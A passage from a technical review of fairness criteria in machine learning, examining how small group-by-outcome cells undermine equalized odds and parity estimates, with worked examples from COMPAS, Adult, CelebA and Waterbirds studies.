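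Larger cells cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it already satisfies equalized odds. By chance, it recognises only 35 of the 50 positive people in the small group's sample, or 70%. A result at least this low happens about 6% of the time. To equalize the measured rates by post-processing the yes-or-no decisions, a developer has to lower the large group's true positive rate to 70%. If that group has 1,900 positive people among its 9,500 members, 190 of them lose a correct decision, and overall accuracy falls by 1.9 points. The change also creates an odds gap of 10 points on new people.

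The sample can also overstate the small group's true positive rate by chance. If the classifier recognises 45 of the 50, the developer lowers the small group's rate instead, and its real true positive rate falls from 80% to about 71%. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because this affects only four or five people in 10,000, but they all belong to the small group. In both cases the developer lowers one group's true positive rate to remove a difference that doesn't exist.

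Under parity, the same classifier selects 17% of the small group, and the typical error in measuring that rate is 1.7 points, compared with 5.7 for the true positive rate. The developer can also correct a parity gap by moving the small group's cutoff, which affects few people. A mistaken correction under equalized odds does more damage because it can change decisions throughout the large group.

Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, prove a bound that includes this effect of small cells on accuracy. It limits the error in estimating the best attainable value of the training objective when the developer demands exact equality. One part of the bound multiplies the size of the penalties by the estimation error for the smallest sample behind any constraint. At the best solution, a penalty measures how much the objective would improve if the constraint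 were slightly looser. In the employer's example, the last step towards parity lost 0.8 correct decisions per 1,000 applicants for each point of gap closed, which is a penalty of 0.08. With that penalty, misjudging a gap by 14 points means misjudging the attainable accuracy by about 1.1 points. When a criterion reduces accuracy by almost nothing, the penalty is near zero and a small cell can do little harm this way.

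The same paper argues for exact equality over a tolerance because the effect of a given tolerance on the solution is hard to predict. On the COMPAS records, a widely used data set on reoffending, exact parity gave the smallest differences in selection rates, about as small as those with a tolerance of 0.01 points. A tolerance of one point left visibly larger differences. The argument is fair when every group is large, but for a cell of 50, requiring equality to within a fraction of a point means fitting noise, and a tolerance matched to the cell's size seems safer.

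### How many records are enough?

Measuring violations as a share of the whole population would avoid the problem of small cells, because a cell with 0.5% of the records would have little influence. Woodworth and colleagues reject this because a classifier could treat the people in such a cell arbitrarily badly and still pass. Comparing rates within cells also gives developers a reason to collect more data on minorities.

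They then ask how many records it takes to tell a classifier with no odds gap from one with a gap of at least g. Their test raises an alarm if the measured gap exceeds g/2. It gives the right answer with probability above 1 − δ if

n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (g² × the share of the smallest cell).

For a gap of 10 points, 95% confidence and a smallest cell with 0.5% of the records, this comes to about 2.1 million records, of which some 10,000 are in that cell. The formula is very cautious. An ordinary margin-of-error calculation requires about 400 people in the cell, or 77,000 records in all. In both calculations, if the cell is ten times rarer, the developer needs ten times as many records.

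Woodworth and colleagues also show that post-processing can't always repair a classifier trained without the criterion. In their example, half of all people have a positive outcome. With one choice of their numbers, a person's group matches the outcome 95% of the time, and another signal matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier uses only the group. Post-processing can't recover the other signal from this classifier's output, so satisfying equalized odds means discarding the group information too, which leaves a classifier that is wrong half the time. A classifier that used only the other signal would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 10%. This problem doesn't arise if the trained model outputs accurate probabilities based on all the data, but it can if the model is restricted, for instance to a few features.

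They prove that training under the constraint alone also makes less than the best use of the data, so they recommend doing both. The developer trains with an approximate constraint on half the records and uses the other half for a randomized correction. The correction sets only four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision, so it is much less able to fit chance patterns than a whole classifier is. They describe the procedure as statistically optimal up to constant factors. But it splits the cell of 50 into two sets of about 25, each with a margin of error of nearly 20 points. They also prove that finding the best classifier this way is computationally intractable in general, and they propose a weaker version of equalized odds that is easier to compute.

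### The experiments of 2018

Agarwal and colleagues avoided that obstacle by assuming that a standard algorithm can solve each weighted problem well enough. They tested their method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four data sets, using three quarters of each for training:

| Data set | Records | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender; in another run, gender and race |
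| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Gender |

Under both criteria, almost all the approaches compared could remove most or all of the violation with little loss of accuracy. The Dutch census data was an exception, with the largest relative rise in error. The game-based method matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Post-processing left no statistically detectable violation, but its error was sometimes higher than the game-based method's at a similar level of fairness.

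These results showed that the method worked with the classifiers of the time and thousands of training records. Even COMPAS, the smallest data set, supplied about 5,900. The experiments did not vary group size, so they did not test how the guarantee depends on cell size.

### Fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on much smaller samples of the COMPAS records. They compared the parity gap between men and women on the training records with the gap on new ones. For every method they tried, the gap was larger on new records, especially when there were few training records, which they call fairness overfitting. Some methods designed to reduce the parity gap increased the difference between the two gaps, in certain cases to twice that of ordinary training.

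Their theory starts from the most that one record can move the measured gap. Under parity, that is at most 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. (They add 2 to avoid dividing by zero.) For groups of 500 and 9,500, this is 0.2 points. Under equalized odds, they use 2/(m + 2), where m is the size of the smallest cell. For a cell of 50, this is 3.8 points. The limit on overfitting is proportional to this maximum change and to the square root of the information that the trained model retains about its training records. If that information were the same under both criteria, the limit would be about 18 times as high for equalized odds.

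The factor of 18 overstates the difference. Part of that factor comes from adding the gaps for the two outcomes and treating both as if they came from the smallest cell. The ordinary margins in the example, 4.4 and 13.9 points, differ by a factor of only 3.2.

The theory also suggests that training would benefit from balanced groups, so they filled half of every training batch with men and half with women. For one parity method, DiffDP, this reduced the gap on new records from 0.056 to 0.042 with 250 training records and from 0.026 to 0.003 with 2,500, so balancing helped less with the smaller sample. Another method, HSIC, had a gap of about 0.10 at both sample sizes without balancing, and balancing reduced it to 0.008 with 2,500 records. Because HSIC's gap stayed the same with ten times as much data, it was probably not due to overfitting. Balancing probably helped HSIC in some other way,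 perhaps by making its penalty work better.

Rare groups appear explicitly in a result by Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*. If p₀ and p₁ are the population shares of two groups, the expected difference between the measured parity gap and the true one is at most

(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) × √((κ + ln 2) / 2n).

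κ is the information that the classifier retains about the groups and features in its training data. The first factor is 4 for two equal groups and 21 when one group makes up 5% of the population. With 10,000 records and a classifier that retains none of this information (κ = 0), the limit is 2.4 points for the equal groups and 12.4 for the unequal ones.

If developers repeatedly check results by group and adjust the model, each check adds to κ. Zamani and colleagues point out that validation scores and decisions about when to stop training also add to κ, even if developers release only the final model. Withholding group membership from a model isn't enough to stop it overfitting its parity gap, because it may still memorise other features of the training records.

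For search engines, *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves a limit on how much the gap can grow from training queries to new ones. The limit is inversely proportional to the share of the smallest group under demographic parity, and to the share of the smallest cell under equalized odds. If the smallest group has a 5% share and the smallest cell has 0.5%, the limit is about ten times as high under equalized odds.

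The theorems therefore differ on how much rarity matters. When a group or cell becomes ten times rarer, Agarwal and colleagues' limits rise by a factor of about 3.2, Konstantinov and Lampert's by a factor of 10, and Zamani and colleagues' by a factor of almost 10 if the group is already small. Zamani and colleagues say that this dependence is not an artefact of their approach, because rare groups need large weights, which increase both the range and the variance of the estimate. But their proof uses only the range, which grows as 1/p. The standard deviation grows as 1/√p, which matches the factor of 3.2 and ordinary margins of error, so that factor is the better guide for most classifiers.

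These limits are all upper bounds on the violation or on the number of records needed, so the actual violation may be much smaller. In an experiment by Konstantinov and Lampert on searches for scientific papers, the smaller group's share of the papers ranged from 46% down to 9%. Their method could reduce the parity gap by 17% on average at the 46% share and by 40% at the 9% share, without a significant loss of ranking quality. For equalized odds, the reductions were 13% and 21%. The method did not become less effective as the group became smaller, although its guarantee became weaker.

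### A loss that no method can avoid

To show that limited data must cost something, one needs a lower bound. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, prove one for parity, using the shifted cutoffs that they also helped to derive. They measure how much worse a classifier is than the best one within the permitted parity gap, with an adjustment so that it can't gain by exceeding the gap. If the most accurate classifier would break the limit, then for the hardest data of a given type every method has an expected loss of at least the order of

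n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

In this formula, d is the number of features, β measures how smoothly the probability of a positive outcome changes with them, and γ is larger when fewer people are close to the cutoff. The left-hand term comes from estimating each person's probability, which a developer has to do even without a fairness criterion. The right-hand term comes from estimating each group's cutoff, which is necessary only for parity.

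The cutoffs are the bigger problem only if γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β). For example, with d = 4, β = 1 and γ = 4, the terms are n^(−0.83) and n^(−0.63), and for 10,000 records the second is about seven times as large, ignoring constants. This happens when few people are near the cutoff. Ordinary classification is then easy, but moving the cutoff barely changes the selection rate, so the sample contains little information about which cutoff would produce parity. In other cases, parity still reduces accuracy as it would with unlimited data, but limited data do not add a loss of a higher order.

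Zeng and colleagues also give an algorithm whose loss under parity matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. On the Adult data, when they set the allowed parity gap to zero, the average gap was still 0.8 points. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for numerical predictions, such as a salary. If predicting the number is statistically harder than estimating how to align the groups' predictions, parity does not change the order of the error.

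The lower bound describes how the loss shrinks as the total number of records increases, but not how it grows as one group becomes rarer, and it covers only demographic parity. Zeng and colleagues expect their approach to extend to equal opportunity. The developer would then have to estimate the cutoffs from only the positive members of each group, which in the example means 50 people instead of 500.

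## Image classifiers trained on group-by-outcome cells

Equalized odds uses cells to evaluate a classifier, but a developer can also use them to train one, by giving the most weight to whichever cell has the most errors. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this worst-cell training on images. Its networks were standard in 2019, so the exact percentages are dated, but the failure it found can affect any network large enough to memorise its training records.

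### What a memorised cell hides

One of Sagawa and colleagues' data sets, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The network has to recognise blond hair, and the groups are men and women. The smallest cell, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. They made the other data set, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. The outcome is the type of bird, and the group is the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

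Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. Worst-cell training gives each cell a weight, raises the weight of cells with high error, and adjusts the network more strongly for images from those cells. This adds less than 5% to the running time. The table gives the percentage of new images that each network classified correctly:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst cell | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst cell |
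|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Worst-cell | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Worst-cell, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Worst-cell, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

In the first two rows, worst-cell training makes no difference on CelebA. By the end of training, both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every cell correctly. The true positive rate was therefore about 100% and the false positive rate about 0% for both men and women, which left no poorly classified cell to improve. The problem appeared only on new images, probably because the network relied on the fact that few men are blond and memorised the 1,387 exceptions, which doesn't help it recognise other blond men. Sagawa and colleagues report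 no improvement from worst-cell training at these settings, but their own figures for Waterbirds show a gain of 17 points.

The remaining rows add regularization, which makes memorising harder. The "strong penalty" discourages large values of the network's parameters and is 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. "Stopped early" means a single pass through the images. Under either restriction the network can't fit every training image, and ordinary training concentrates the errors in the small cells. Regularization without worst-cell training lowered accuracy in the worst cell. With the strong penalty on CelebA, that accuracy was only 40% even on the training images. Worst-cell training raised it to 93%, and most of the gain carried over to new images.

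When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-cell training raised accuracy in the worst cell on CelebA from 47.8% to 88.9% but lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. That cell, blond men, is less than 1% of the images, so its improvement adds only about 0.4 points to the average. Additional errors in the other three cells must have lowered the average by about 2.4 points.

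Small cells remain at a disadvantage even with regularization. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and new images in the smallest cell, and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each cell's training error, where C is a constant and n is the number of images in the cell. This term depends on cell size in the same way as Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee. The adjustment pushes training error lower in small cells, to leave room for their larger drop in accuracy on new images. It raised accuracy in the worst cell from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest cell is 25 times as large, accuracy in the worst cell rose by only 1.1 points.

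The Waterbirds results also depended on unusually good data for tuning. Sagawa and colleagues chose C and the other settings using a validation set in which each type of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. A developer who set aside 1,199 images with the original imbalance would have about 14 waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 85% on those images would have a margin of error of almost 19 points, too wide to tell most of the settings apart. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be noisier in practice.

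They also divided CelebA much more finely, into 64 cells, by replacing gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and adding four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. Accuracy in the worst of the original four cells was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the program used those four cells and 37.8% with ordinary training. A developer who doesn't know exactly which cells matter can still get most of the benefit, at least when the data set is this large.

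### A high minimum is not equality

Accuracy within a cell is the true positive rate for people with the positive outcome and one minus the false positive rate for people with the negative outcome. Worst-cell training raises the lowest of these four accuracies. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across the two groups, so the two goals can lead to different classifiers. Suppose one classifier has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, and another has 95% in group A and 85% in group B. Both have a false positive rate of 10% in each group. Worst-cell training would select the second classifier, because its lowest cell accuracy is 85% rather than 80%, but only the first satisfies equalized odds.

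The goals are still related. If every cell has an accuracy of at least 88.9%, as in the tuned CelebA network, every true positive rate is at least 88.9% and every false positive rate is at most 11.1%, so the odds gap can't exceed 11.1 points.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, show how one goal turns into the other. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two groups, and let λ be the importance of equality. A developer might minimise

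(1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂|, which equals 2λ × the larger error + (1 − 2λ)(e₁ + e₂).

At λ = 1/2, only the larger error counts, which is the worst-case goal. Above 1/2, the total error has a negative weight, so the formula can reward extra mistakes. With errors of 10% and 20% and λ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.14. Raising the first group's error to 20% lowers the result to 0.08, although nobody is better off. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who deliberately teaches the stronger pupils badly. They conclude that a gap can be a good measure of unfairness but a bad training target. They accept, though, that some decision-makers may prefer a lottery to any inequality.

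The same argument applies to the four cells. The worst-cell training objective doesn't reward making a well-served cell worse unless that helps the worst one, whereas strict equalized odds may require making a well-served cell worse even when no other cell benefits.

### Fairness penalties in large networks

Memorising training records also interferes with methods that aim at equality. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow toolkit. MinDiff aims for equal opportunity by penalising a network when its scores for truly positive people are distributed differently in the two groups. They trained networks of several widths on CelebA, with and without the penalty. Networks wider than about 11 could fit every training image.

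| Width | TPR gap without penalty | TPR gap with penalty | Error without penalty | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 19 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

In the largest network, the penalty raised the error by 0.4 percentage points and barely changed the gap. Once the network fits all its training images, its true positive rate on them is 100% for both men and women, so the penalty has no gap to correct. Agarwal and colleagues' training game would have the same problem, because it raises penalties only for violations on the training records.

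On CelebA, the contrast between small and large networks comes mainly from the narrowest network. The penalty had similarly small effects at widths 9 and 19, which lie on either side of the threshold. The contrast is clearer on Waterbirds, where the penalty substantially reduced the gap for small networks and did not reduce it for large ones.

Veldanda and colleagues point out that demographic parity is an exception. A network that fits every training record selects each group at its base rate, so the parity gap on those records equals the difference in base rates and the penalty stays active. They didn't test parity, however, and Laakom and colleagues found fairness overfitting, which suggests that an active penalty may not work on new people.

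Regularization helped here too. One form, flooding, reverses the direction of training whenever the ordinary training error falls below a chosen level, so the error never reaches zero. After Veldanda and colleagues set a separate threshold for each gender to bring the gap within 10 points, the widest CelebA network had an error of 5.8% without the fairness penalty, 6.1% with the penalty alone, and 4.7% with the penalty plus either flooding or early stopping. The narrowest network's error never fell below 5.8%. On Waterbirds, flooding had little effect, and early stopping or a penalty on large parameters worked better. Their main CelebA comparison doesn't include regularization without the fairness penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from regularization and how much from the fairness penalty.

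### Reweighting the cells

A simpler way to use cells is to give their records fixed weights before training. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, use

weight = people in the group / people in the cell.

In the employer's group A, which has 400 qualified and 400 unqualified applicants, each applicant gets a weight of 2. In group B, the 40 qualified applicants get a weight of 5 each, and the 160 unqualified applicants get 1.25 each. Qualified and unqualified applicants then have the same total weight within each group, as if both base rates were 50%.

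A logistic regression with its own baseline for each group shows why this narrows the odds gap. Training makes the model's average score in each group equal the group's base rate, so a group with a lower base rate gets lower scores overall, and fewer of its qualified members pass the cutoff. After FairBalance's reweighting, the average score of qualified people and that of unqualified people add up to 1 in every group.

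Only the sum of the two averages has to match across groups, so they could be 0.8 and 0.2 in one group and 0.6 and 0.4 in another where outcomes are harder to predict. Reweighting removes the part of the odds gap that comes from different base rates, but it can leave the part that comes from outcomes being harder to predict in one group.

Yu and colleagues tested logistic regression on random splits of eight data sets. Two of them, Adult and COMPAS, had four groups defined by sex and race, and so eight cells. They also tested an older method, Reweighing, which gives every group the same ratio of positive to negative weight but keeps the overall ratio found in the data:

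| Data and method | Accuracy | Largest TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, no weights | 85% | 19 points |
| Adult, Reweighing | 84% | 17 points |
| Adult, FairBalance | 81% | 8 points |
| COMPAS, no weights | 67% | 23 points |
| COMPAS, Reweighing | 67% | 11 points |
| COMPAS, FairBalance | 66% | 7 points |

Most of FairBalance's accuracy loss on Adult probably comes from balancing the outcomes. Only a quarter of the people earn more than $50,000, but after reweighting they carry as much total weight as everyone else, so the model predicts high incomes too often. It still ranks people almost as well as before, with the area under its ROC curve falling only from 0.91 to 0.90. On COMPAS, where nearly half of the defendants reoffended, there is less imbalance to correct, and accuracy hardly changes.

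The benefit is hard to see in very small data sets. On records of 297 heart patients, FairBalance reduced the typical gap in true positive rates from 11 percentage points to 9, but the middle half of the results spanned about 10 points with or without it.

Yu and colleagues also tried weights of 1 / people in the cell, which give every cell the same total weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared an equivalent scheme with worst-cell training. On Waterbirds, this scheme makes each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land count 21 times as much as in ordinary training. With regularization, accuracy in the worst cell reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for worst-cell training. On MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, worst-cell accuracy was 64.8% with equal weights, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with worst-cell training. Sagawa and colleagues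 think the equal weights overemphasised a rare cell that the network could already fit. Worst-cell training lowers a cell's relative weight once its error has fallen, which fixed weights can't do.

### Aligning the cells inside a network

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, use the cells to change the information available to the classifier. The first part of their network turns each person's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the second part predicts the outcome from it. Two other networks, called adversaries, try to predict the person's group from the representation, one for people with positive outcomes and the other for people with negative outcomes. Training adjusts the representation so that the outcome remains predictable but both adversaries predict group poorly.

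If the representations of people with positive outcomes have the same distribution in both groups, any rule based only on those representations selects the same share of these people from each group. The same holds for people with negative outcomes, so matching the distributions exactly for each outcome guarantees equalized odds. Matching the groups' overall distributions, regardless of outcome, would give demographic parity instead.

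Zhao and colleagues also wanted equal accuracy, which equalized odds doesn't guarantee. They show that, under equalized odds,

difference in accuracy = difference in base rates × |FPR − (1 − TPR)|.

For the employer, this is 0.3 × |0.1 − 0.2| = 0.03, the gap between 85% and 88% found earlier. To make this quantity small, the network is trained to minimise the sum of the error rates for people with positive and negative outcomes, which weights the two rates equally.

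On Adult, three methods that align representations within each outcome all had a small odds gap between men and women. Only the full method, with the balanced errors, cut the accuracy gap from about 12 points to almost zero, but it made noticeably more errors overall. This looks like the problem FairBalance had on the same data, since both methods treat the high-earning quarter as if it were half the population. On COMPAS, where outcomes and groups are nearly balanced, the full method lost less accuracy than the other fair representation methods.

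The smallest cell on Adult, high-earning women, still had about 1,100 training records. With only 50, the network could probably defeat the adversary by memorising those records, and the women's representations might not match on new data.

### A separate model for each group

Reweighting and alignment keep one model for everybody, which can fail badly when the groups follow different patterns. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, construct a case with 604 people in one group and 600 in the other. Feature values that make a positive outcome twice as likely as a negative one in the first group make it half as likely in the second. A single model that ignores group membership fits the first group's pattern, because that group has four more people, and misclassifies 33% of the first group and 67% of the second. Requiring equal accuracy brings both error rates to 50%. With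 a separate model for each group, both are 33%.

Giving the model each person's group may not be enough. The published version of *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork et al., 2018) gives an example where one feature predicts the outcome perfectly, but in opposite directions in the two groups. A linear model can add a fixed amount for group membership, but it must give the feature the same weight for everyone, so it can't exceed 50% accuracy in both groups. Two linear models, one for each group, make no errors. A large enough decision tree could learn both patterns by itself.

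Training a separate model for each group doesn't automatically satisfy either criterion. Dwork and colleagues train several models for each group, each selecting a different number of people, and then choose the combination with the best balance of accuracy and equality. They prove that this finds the best combination for demographic parity, because once the number selected from a group is fixed, a more accurate model is at least as good. The proof doesn't cover equal true positive rates, because the best combination might then include a deliberately less accurate model for one group. They note that some jurisdictions forbid using different models for different groups in decisions such as hiring.

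The disadvantage of separate models is that each learns from fewer records. Suppose there are 20 types of applicant, and for each type one outcome has a 60% chance and the other 40%. A model that always predicts the more likely outcome for each type is right 60% of the time. The large group has enough records for its model to learn which outcome is more likely for every type. The small group has only 5 records per type if it has 100 members, and 25 if it has 500. Its model predicts whichever outcome was more common in those records, which is actually the less likely one for 32% of types with 5 records each and 15% with 25.

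| Types for which the small group's likelier outcome is the opposite | Large group's model | Own model, 100 records | Own model, 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 53.7% | 56.9% |
| 2 of 20 | 58% | 53.7% | 56.9% |
| 5 of 20 | 55% | 53.7% | 56.9% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 53.7% | 56.9% |

These figures are accuracy in the small group. With 100 members, a separate model helps only if the pattern is reversed for at least 7 of the 20 types, while with 500 members, 4 types are enough. A finer division helps a small group when the majority's pattern would cause more errors than the group's own small sample would. Dividing the 500 people into five subgroups of 100 would lower their accuracy from 56.9% to 53.7%, unless the subgroups also differed from one another.

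Dwork and colleagues calculate a similar threshold for their own method. Let Δ be the most by which two groups can disagree about how much better one classifier is than another. Their error bound is lowest when the program ignores all other groups' records if the group has at least

(2/Δ²) × ln(2 × number of candidate classifiers / δ)

records of its own, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, this is about 2,100 records if Δ is 10 points, 530 if it is 20 and 85 if it is 50. Smaller groups should borrow the other records at a reduced weight. In practice Δ is unknown, so in their experiments Dwork and colleagues chose the weight by testing on held-out records. Across 47 data sets, with an arbitrary feature standing in for the group, their method improved performance much more often than it reduced it. Ustun and colleagues point out that some groups in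 those experiments still ended up worse off.

They propose using separate models only if each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as the single model and every other group's model. With two groups and 1,000 candidate classifiers, their formula requires about 46,000 records per group to prove this when the measured advantage is 10 points, and four times as many when it is 5. Like most such bounds, it is very cautious. In practice, they split the data one attribute at a time and use held-out records to reject splits that harm a group. This procedure might give young men and old men separate models but keep all women together if there are too few young women to support their own model.

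The groups need not be demographic at all. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a small neural network to sort people into groups, together with a logistic regression for each group. They compared this with a single model and with separate models for two groups defined by race, sex or age:

| Data set | Records | Single model | Split by attribute | Two learned groups |
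|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending | 4,743 | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |

Splitting by a demographic attribute lowered overall accuracy on all four data sets. The loss was almost 5 points with 1,000 records and less than 1 point with more than 45,000, which is consistent with the main problem being fewer records per model. The learned groups did better than the single model, but they also used a neural network, so some of the gain may come from a more flexible model and not from better groups. Differences in training may also matter, since Yu and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression reached 85% on Adult, higher than all three of Cai and colleagues' results.

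## Recidivism scores: costs, and groups too small to measure

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there with their records over the following two years. The positive decision here is a medium or high score, which is bad for the person who gets it. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend had such a score, compared with 23% of white ones. Among defendants who did reoffend, the figures were 72% and 52%. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

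Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. The smallest of the four cells, white defendants who reoffended, has 966 people. The 95% margin of error is about 3 points for the 21-point gap in false positive rates and about 4 for the 20-point gap in true positive rates. COMPAS also violated demographic parity, giving 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants a medium or high score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake had little effect on the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who didn't.

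### The cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the trade-off between equality and preventing violent crime in Broward County. They used data on 3,377 black and white defendants and counted anyone arrested for a violent crime within two years as positive. They trained their own risk model without race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. For each fairness criterion, they looked for the cutoffs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data, with 70% used for training and choosing cutoffs and 30% for testing.

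| Criterion | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The baseline is a single cutoff for everyone, which would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of those who are black and 14% of those who are white.

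The 9% increase is relative to a fairly small number. About 16% of the defendants in ProPublica's violent-crime data reoffended violently. Together with the detention rates above, this implies that under a single cutoff, roughly 220 of the 3,377 defendants would be released and then commit a violent crime. Parity would add about 20 people, and equal false positive rates about 15. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each additional release of a violent reoffender also means detaining someone who would not have reoffended violently, so it adds two errors. Accuracy would therefore fall by roughly 1.2 points under parity and 0.9 under equal false positive rates.

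The study is weak evidence about which criterion reduces safety more. The difference between 9% and 7% comes to four or five people. Equal false positive rates are also only half of equalized odds. Adding the other half, equal true positive rates, can't make the best rule any safer, so full equalized odds might reduce safety more than parity here.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. In an invented example, two groups have the same average risk, but one has more people at very high risk. A single cutoff would result in more detentions in that group, so parity requires different cutoffs for the two groups. The rough rule that parity reduces accuracy when base rates differ is therefore incomplete, because the shape of the risk distribution also matters.

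They partly favor the single cutoff, because separate cutoffs can release a black defendant and detain a white one who is equally risky. They expect US courts to examine separate cutoffs very strictly. They also found that COMPAS scores meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants who scored seven, for example, 60% of white people and 61% of black people reoffended. But they warn that this property, called calibration, doesn't rule out discrimination. If 20% of white defendants reoffend, a malicious official could ignore everything known about them as individuals and rate them all at 20%. The ratings would be calibrated, yet a cutoff of 30% would release every white defendant.

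### Eight defendants in a test set

ProPublica compared two large groups, but the same records also contain very small groups, which can ruin an evaluation that includes them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's post-processing method, which sets cutoffs for each group, to eight prediction tasks from seven data sources, including reoffending, income, passing the bar exam, loan default and school grades. Narla used up to three kinds of model on each task: logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the last). Narla ran the method on each of the 21 combinations of task and model, once under demographic parity and once under equalized odds.

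On the published figures, the parity constraint narrowed the parity gap in only 12 of the 21 combinations, and the equalized odds constraint narrowed the odds gap in 15. This looks like a poor result for a method designed to remove those gaps. Much of it comes from a handful of people. The COMPAS test set has 1,235 defendants, of whom seven are Asian and one is Native American. The test set for Folktables, a collection of US census records, has 20,000 people, including 30 in two tiny groups. Narla recalculated the parity gaps without groups of fewer than 30 test records:

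| Data and model | Parity gap before and after, all groups | Before and after, groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Folktables, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
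| Folktables, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

The constraint appears to widen the gap in four of the six cases when every group is included, but it narrows the gap in all six when the tiny groups are excluded. The odds gap is just as sensitive to the tiny groups. For gradient boosting on COMPAS, before any constraint was applied, the odds gap was 1.000 with them and 0.296 without them.

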